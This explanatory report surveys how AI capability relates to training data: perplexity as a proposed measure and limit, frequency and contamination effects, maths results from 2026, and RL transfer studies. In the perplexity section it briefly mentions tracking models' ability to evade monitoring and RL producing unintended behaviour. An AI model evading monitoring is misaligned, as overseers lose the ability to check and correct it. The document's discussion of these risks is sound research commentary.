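The unevenness is larger in real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

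These rates depend on which tasks the staff chose to hand over, and watching a training run may be an easier job, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from training data. But a manager could not have guessed from the agents' overall capability score alone that one job was three times as likely to succeed as the other.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of capability that does not depend on choosing tasks. He bases this proposal, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), on the argument that most AI methods draw on the intelligence of a model trained to compress text. Compression and prediction are equivalent here, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

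Pachocki also proposed using the measure to slow development. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of its models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Even someone who thinks perplexity is the best measure of general capability cannot use it to predict which tasks models will be able to do next.

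These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94. As Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase, and code is more predictable than most writing. Measuring loss on code also makes it harder to judge breadth. Developers now train models more heavily on code, so the loss on code could fall much faster than the loss on other text.

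*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes a further problem with comparing losses between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

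Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. He says loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning.

Two Chinese accounts of the reply, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), give the figures behind it. They list the losses of several OpenAI models alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Two of the models, o1 and o3, write out long reasoning before they answer.

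| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Several of Anthropic's models show the same pattern, as their scores rose from 130 to 140 while the loss hardly changed.

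Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by adjusting training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. As an extreme example, the researcher Vladimir Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as you like. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Kaplan would track loss together with the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

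We can roughly estimate how much models improve without any fall in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a line to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. For a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best downloadable models were improving overall. The result was much the same for losses on web text, code and a mixture of other documents, so the choice of code may not matter much. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the most advanced models, which companies keep private.

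OpenAI's history suggests that the share varies a lot over time. Its models' loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Yet the best ECI score across the industry began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI.

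Since early 2026 the opposite has happened. Cotra and Denain of the evaluation group METR calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster than before, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. ECI shows no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on most benchmarks a model can write many tokens before it answers, and some models use them better than others.

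## How closely does competence follow the training data?

Average loss does not show how well a model handles things that rarely appear in its training text. When a developer publishes a model and its training text, researchers can count how often a number or fact appears in the text and compare that with the model's accuracy on questions involving it. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that accuracy depended heavily on frequency, even on tasks where frequency should make no difference. The accuracy of newer models depends on it much less, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody had written down.

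### Counting examples in the training text

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often whole numbers appeared in the Pile, the public text collection GPT-J was trained on. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two worked examples in the prompt.

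GPT-J answered 36% of multiplication problems correctly, but its accuracy varied with how often the first number appeared in its training data, the Pile. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the tenth of problems with the most common first numbers than on the tenth with the least common. Problems starting with 24 and problems starting with 23 differed by more than 20 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile. On addition, which GPT-J mostly got right, the gap between the top and bottom tenths was 16.8 points.

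Some of this gap probably has nothing to do with frequency. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in text and also easy to multiply. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the training text and see whether accuracy changes.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only about 60% of the documents they checked by hand contained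 anything useful for the question.

The team then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the matching documents for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many matching documents, so the documents themselves made the difference. It barely changed on questions with few, since both models usually got those wrong. Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but the team extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM, to do well on such questions.

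Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that match pictures to captions or draw pictures from descriptions. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as particular animals and activities, appeared in the training data. Performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples. For example, if a model gained 10 points on a species of bird when the number of pictures went from 100 to 1,000, it would need 10,000 pictures to gain another 10 points and 100,000 to gain 10 more.

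Frequent concepts might also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check whether this explained the relationship with frequency, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test items from a collection of 200 million captioned images and analysed models trained on the rest. The relationship remained. Since most concepts are rare in every collection they examined, gathering more web data is an inefficient way to improve performance on rare concepts. But these models do not work through problems in steps, so the result may not apply to current language models.

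How often something appears in the training data should matter more for facts than for methods. Nobody can work out where Dante was born from documents about other poets, but Ruis and colleagues found that a model can learn to calculate the slope of a line from many documents with different numbers.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A second group of studies changed a detail of a task without changing how it is solved, so that the new version was rarer in text but not obviously harder.

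In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Moving each letter back by the same number of places decodes the message for any of the 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

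GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shift ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on all the others. This seems to be because people write about those three more often online. A shift of 1 is the natural first example in an explanation, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 by convention. GPT-4 could spell nearly every word in a separate test, so trouble identifying individual letters doesn't explain the low scores.

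GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was likely text. On one cipher, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled sequences of words. When it failed, it often wrote a fluent sentence that had little to do with the message. For example, it decoded a message about something not having been planned from the beginning, encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." One would expect this kind of error from a system trained to predict likely text.

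Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of the Python programming language that counts from one instead of zero. Their clearest example is addition in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 6 is written as 12. GPT-4 got every two-digit addition right in the usual base 10 and 23% right in base 9. Asking it to reason step by step raised the base-9 score to 39%. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use.

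The team tested GPT-4 on the unusual rule itself by asking what number comes next in base 9, and it answered correctly 90% of the time. So it usually got the rule right but often failed to apply it.

Wu and colleagues don't think GPT-4 was only reciting. When they put 16 worked examples in the prompt, the base-9 score rose to 88%. Models that were better at the usual version of a task were also generally better at the altered version, which suggests that part of the skill carried over. Some altered tasks may also be harder for reasons other than rarity, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Many people would also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to answer quickly.

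### How newer models do

These results are now mostly out of date. In 2024 McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. GPT-4 had scored 76% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

The gap came back on harder tests. When all the words began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding a cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. Even when o1 got both versions of a task right, it sometimes wrote much more reasoning for the rare one.

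Later models are better at ciphers. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, report that OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 98.4% of seven-letter words across all 25 shifts when it used the most reasoning. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 79.5%. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's, because common single words are easier to decode than the whole sentences GPT-4 was given. Even so, both models did much better than GPT-4, which failed on 22 of the 25 shifts.

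Models in 2026 still sometimes struggle when the prompt contradicts what they have learned. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed the values in a database but kept the questions the same. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the original and altered versions when it only had to read one cell. When the questions required it to combine tables or reason through more steps, it did 10 points worse on the altered version at the middle level of difficulty and 19 points worse at the hardest. Stronger models were better at the longer questions, but a gap remained.

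The reason models fail on rare facts has changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that comes before it in the article. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which famous band played its first concert there.

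GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. The researchers used page views as a rough guide to how rare a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the less popular facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning cut that difference from about 21 points to 12.5.

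If a model has already stored a fact, developers can train it to recall the fact more reliably or let it reason for longer, and either may work better than collecting another document that states the fact. This weakens the idea that rare knowledge always requires much more data. But developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in training data, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge about specialist fields and particular cultures. Some of that knowledge may be missing from the models altogether.

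### When the test is in the training data

McCoy and colleagues put their test sentences and GPT-4's answers online in 2023, so later models may have trained on them. Researchers call a test contaminated if a model's training data contains its questions or close copies of them. The model's score then partly measures memory.

Contamination is hard to avoid when the training data is a large part of the web, because benchmarks are often available for download and people discuss the answers on forums. The simplest precaution is to search the training data for the test questions and delete any matches, as the Olmo 3 team did with some of its practice problems. This can miss translations and rewordings, and it doesn't help much if the developer has made thousands of new practice tasks in the same style as the test. A high score then shows that the model can do that style of task, which may be useful,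 but not that it would do well on a different style.

Researchers can also write new problems after the training data has been collected, or take them from a competition held since then. The model can't have memorised the solutions, though a new problem may be very similar to an old one. The problems may not be new to the next model, which may have trained on them.

Rewriting an old problem takes less work. If a question asks how long a train takes to travel 120 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, a researcher can change the numbers and see whether the model still gets it right. Changing a rule, as Wu and colleagues did, is a stricter version of the same test. They point out that the new version might be harder, which would make the model look more dependent on memory than it is, or might also be common online, which would make the model look less dependent.

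### Open problems solved in 2026

An open mathematical problem is the strictest kind of fresh problem, because nobody knows the answer when the test begins.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map turns three numbers into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first one.

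In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to show that this is false. They found a map in three dimensions that has the required determinant but cannot be reversed (The Next Web, *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*). Other mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

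Claude found the counterexample even though its training text pointed away from one. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that when Cook asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery, Claude said nobody had found a counterexample. Anthropic (2026) reports something similar about another of Claude's results, on the Riemann zeta function. Claude at first doubted its finding, and the company suggests this may be because Claude's training text describes open problems as very difficult and AI models as limited.

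The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions set out in 2000, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and OpenAI checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.

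This took an enormous amount of searching. In a description quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says its agents worked for about 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is nearly half as much text as most large language models were trained on before Chinchilla. OpenAI had tried all the open Millennium Prize Problems, so the agents' success on this one does not show how often they succeed.

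### Recall, recombination and new methods

These results show that models can do more than recall. There are at least two ways to go beyond recall: recombining known methods to solve a problem that nobody had solved with them, and inventing a method that is not in the literature.

The Navier–Stokes result looks more like recombination. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already seen a possible way to make the equations blow up, using a part of them that others often overlooked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, using Anthropic's models. In August they used the approach to prove that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. The Next Web reports that they published computer-checkable versions of this result and two related ones.

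Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute matters for deciding who gets credit and how much the agents had to discover for themselves. But even if they had the general approach from the start, they still had to turn it into a complete proof of something mathematicians had been trying to settle for decades.

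The Jacobian counterexample is harder to classify, because the map is not enough to establish how the model found it. The model could have had a new idea or searched at length among familiar kinds of map. Nobody can show that a method is completely new to a model without knowing everything in its training data. Most human mathematics also builds on known techniques, so recombining them is not a low standard.

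Recombination alone can also greatly reduce how much data a developer needs. A hundred techniques form 4,950 pairs. A model that can only imitate needs examples of each pair, but a model that can combine techniques might only need to learn the hundred separately.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, guided by the prompt, and that this is more than repetition but less than general reasoning. This view fits many of the findings above, but some of the paper's evidence is out of date. It cites a test of noticing social blunders on which the best models scored about half as well as children aged 9 to 11, but those models were versions of Flan-T5, a much older and weaker family. The results from 2026 show that models can extrapolate much further than such tests suggested, at least in mathematics.

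Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject, however. There are textbooks, papers and worked solutions on almost every part of it, and developers add more when they train models. Computers can also check many answers and proofs, so models can practise extensively during training and discard failed attempts when they work on a new problem.

Many kinds of work offer a model neither a large number of relevant examples nor a reliable way to check its work. If 10,000 agents wrote millions of messages about which experiments a laboratory should run next year, they would have few written records of how good researchers make such decisions, and no program could pick out the best proposal. The mathematical results show that a model can go well beyond its training text when it has both advantages, but they are weak evidence that it could do so without them.

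## Does reinforcement learning in a few domains carry over to others?

Developers have concentrated reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check the answers. If the gains carry over to fields such as planning, law or medicine, developers will need fewer practice tasks there. Experiments since 2025 have found gains, losses and no change in other domains, sometimes after training on the same problems. Gains most often carry over between tasks with similar solutions, and some of the apparent carry-over comes from the model learning to give its answer in the expected form.

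### How a score changes the model

Most of these experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem, as in the multiplication example earlier. How strongly it reinforces or discourages an attempt depends on the attempt's reward, R, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

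Researchers call A the advantage. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If six of the eight were correct, A would be +0.58 for each correct attempt and −1.73 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to A. A correct attempt at a problem the model usually fails therefore has a bigger effect than a correct attempt at one it usually solves.

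All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. If a correct attempt includes a mistake that the model later fixed, training reinforces the mistake too. It takes many attempts to distinguish the steps that regularly lead to correct answers from those that happened to appear in a correct attempt.

One lucky group should not change the model too much, so GRPO also limits each update. Let r be the attempt's probability under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In the version that Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) give in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training maximises the average of

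min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" moves r to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. With ε = 0.2, there is no further benefit from making a good attempt more than 20% likelier in one update.

Because the reward doesn't show how to solve the problem, a model has to produce a correct attempt by itself before RL can reinforce it. But supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a solution that the model would almost never have written.

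### Practice and imitation on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared RL and SFT directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, only on mathematics problems. In the RL version, the model attempted the problems and a program checked its final answers. In the SFT version, it imitated correct solutions to the same problems from a larger Qwen model that reasons at length.

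| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods taught the model a lot of mathematics, but SFT made it much worse at several other things. The team saw a similar pattern in more than 20 reasoning models released by other groups. Those models differ in many ways besides the training method, so the controlled comparison is more convincing.

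RL also changed the model less than SFT did, keeping its token probabilities on the same text closer to the original model's. The words RL made more likely were mostly connecting words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task. This makes sense because RL trains a model on its own writing, whereas SFT trains it on someone else's.

Most of the 55-point planning gain in the table probably came from how the team ran the test, for example from whether the untrained model gave its answers in a form the scoring program could read. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model on the same benchmark. It scored 54.3 before training, compared with 10.7 in the table, and 66.1 after RL on mathematics.

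### Gains and losses outside the training domain

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less carry-over in *Breaking Barriers*, which compared 18 openly available models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects it covered and lowered it by 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 outside it, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 points in its own subject and 24 outside it.

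The team also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on questions that require knowledge of a field. None improved by a statistically significant amount outside its own domain, and the mathematics and programming copies got significantly worse. A different model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, gained 6.47 points in mathematics but only 1.41 points outside it.

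Among the 18 released models, training in mathematics was associated with better programming, and vice versa. But models trained in either subject or both scored slightly lower than before, by 0.27 points, on questions about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming share a way of reasoning, with definite steps and exact rules, that the other subjects lack.

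They also left out base models, which have only been pretrained, because these often can't follow basic instructions. Huan and colleagues started with a base model, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A base model can improve on almost any test by learning to answer the question and then stop, but a model that already does this has to improve in some other way.

Li and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier and smaller base model, on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and combinations of these. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

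| Practice | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Programming | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |

After reinforcement learning (RL) on programming problems, the base model's score rose from 0.27% to 31.24% on one puzzle test but fell from 17.86% to 13.85% on the other. The gain may only show that the model learned to present its answers properly, since an instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.5% on the first test without any RL.

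Training on two domains together can cause a larger loss than either causes alone. Training on mathematics lowered the programming score slightly and training on puzzles raised it, but training on both cut it by a third. Adding programming problems to the mixture prevented this drop. The model trained on all three domains had the best average score, although it was worse at puzzles than the model trained only on puzzles.

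The wording around a question can affect a model's score more than any of the factors above. The team trained the instruction-tuned model on puzzles using one template, which is the fixed text that surrounds the user's question. The model then scored 73.2% on a mathematics test with that template and 1.8% with another common one. The higher score shows that it could still do the mathematics, so a low score after RL doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost a skill.

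In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output rose mainly after training on those same tasks. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well as training only on the domain being tested, and sometimes better.

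Their explanation is that Qwen2.5 had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so reinforcement learning on almost any kind of task could bring those skills out. But Alibaba has not published the pretraining text, and the domains also differ in other ways, including difficulty. Even within mathematics and programming, training on other domains raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

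The difficulty of the practice problems also affects performance in other domains. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a full range raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on a test of simple programming from 82.3 to 73.1. A developer who chooses practice problems only to improve mathematics could therefore make the model worse at something else without noticing.

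The strongest evidence for broad carry-over comes from puzzles generated by programs. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 puzzle generators, each with a program that checks the answers, and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve carrying out a procedure step by step, raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score to 45.6%, even though it hardly improved at the games. Scores fell slightly on a few tasks, including puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

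All these tasks come from one library, so they may be more alike than their names suggest. The researchers tested two models on mathematics benchmarks from outside the library after training on its mathematics tasks. One model gained 9.7 points on the harder benchmark and the other only 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on the easier one.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a language model on video games improves its performance on other reasoning problems. Their *GlyphBench* turns games into grids of text characters, and a model plays by naming actions. They trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems, and tested all three on problems from Reasoning Gym. The original model scored 56.0%, the copy trained on games 63.5%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the programming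 copy 59.0%.

Training on games helped, which is striking, but its lead over training on mathematics is small and comes from a single run of each. The model trained on mathematics did better when the researchers allowed only short answers. Some of the games-trained model's improvement came from finishing its answers within the length limit, which it hit in 6.5% of attempts, compared with 22.6% for the original model. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that training on games did not clearly change performance on recent mathematics competitions or on repairing real software.

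### New abilities or likelier answers

RL might improve a model's score only by making the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. To test this, researchers let a model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Pass@N is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test.

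Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the original model would usually solve both problems within 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models from several families did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

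With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the successful attempts at the hardest problems the models had solved. On a test of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The base models also assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that RL had made existing solutions easier to reach and had not taught new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did let models solve problems that the base models couldn't.

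Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe experiments that also support this view. Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. Such rewards can't teach a model which solutions are correct, so the ability must have been there already. The effect is much weaker in other model families.

For most users, though, pass@1 matters more than pass@256. Someone who asks a question once benefits greatly if the success rate rises from 1% to 50%, whether or not this counts as a new ability. Many attempts help only if there is a reliable way to pick out the correct one.

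Several groups have also challenged the finding. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. According to a summary by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, the trained model found strategies that the original model could not find even with extensive sampling, mainly on tasks where the original had done badly. Longer training may therefore produce new strategies where shorter runs did not.

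Cheng, Hao and colleagues got mixed results. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over the base model at 64 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage throughout. On a logic puzzle that is probably rare in pretraining text, both sizes solved more problems than their base models even with many attempts. The models also solved more problems given many attempts when the researchers made them choose their words more randomly. The researchers think RL narrows the range of answers a model tries, so the results partly depend on this setting.

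### The same problems with opposite results

The most informative comparison so far is by Cheng, Huang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. In each of 200 updates, each model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, which comes to about 1.6 million attempts per model in total.

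| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Gemma before | Gemma after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
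| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen and Gemma both improved at competition mathematics. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although a few of the changes were smaller than one point. A developer could not have predicted from Qwen's results how the same training would affect Gemma.

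Unlike Qwen3-14B-Base, Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been through post-training, so it probably had less to learn about how to answer questions. The models also come from different makers, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

Individual answers help explain some of the losses. One tool-use problem asked for facts about axolotls, and the correct response was a single request to a search tool. The original Qwen model made the request and stopped. After RL, it made the same request, then invented a continuation of the conversation and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong. The model could still write the correct request, but a program that expected only one could not have used the answer.

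The results for SFT were more extreme. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 tests and Gemma on all 14, and both scored exactly zero on two of them. Some of these zeros probably mean that the models had stopped answering in the required form, since they are unlikely to have lost all knowledge of a subject. In mathematics, though, SFT was far better for Qwen, raising its AIME 2024 score to 63.0, compared with 33.1 for RL. Huan and colleagues had found RL slightly ahead. They had also found that RL brought small gains in following instructions and spotting false statements, where Cheng, Huang and colleagues found losses. Both teams used the same base model and very similar data, so details of the training and testing clearly affect the outcome.

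The pass@N results were also mixed. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes across a grid, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set raised Qwen's pass@1024 to 67%. RL on mathematics lowered Gemma's pass@1 from 9.1% to 7.3% but raised its pass@1024 from 16% to 30%. The mathematics training therefore let both models solve more problems in an unrelated task when given 1,024 attempts at each, though Gemma became less likely to solve one on the first attempt.

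On AIME 2024, by contrast, Qwen's pass@1 doubled while its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. On AIME 2025, both rose. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these two results are weaker evidence than they look. The fall in 2024 came from two problems, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. A different random sample of attempts could easily have reversed it.

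### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain these results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked at how the Qwen model solved problems before and after RL on mathematics. They took 240 problems, collected 16 answers to each from both versions, and had another AI model group the answers by strategy. For example, searching every possible case and simplifying an equation would count as different strategies, but two answers that used the same method and made different arithmetic mistakes would be grouped together.

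The original model used an average of 3.24 strategies per problem, and the RL-trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original's 16 answers to the same problem. On one programming problem, the original always compared every pair of positions in a text, while the RL-trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers. The faster search may not have been new to the model, because a strategy that the original uses once in 100 attempts would usually be missing from 16 answers.

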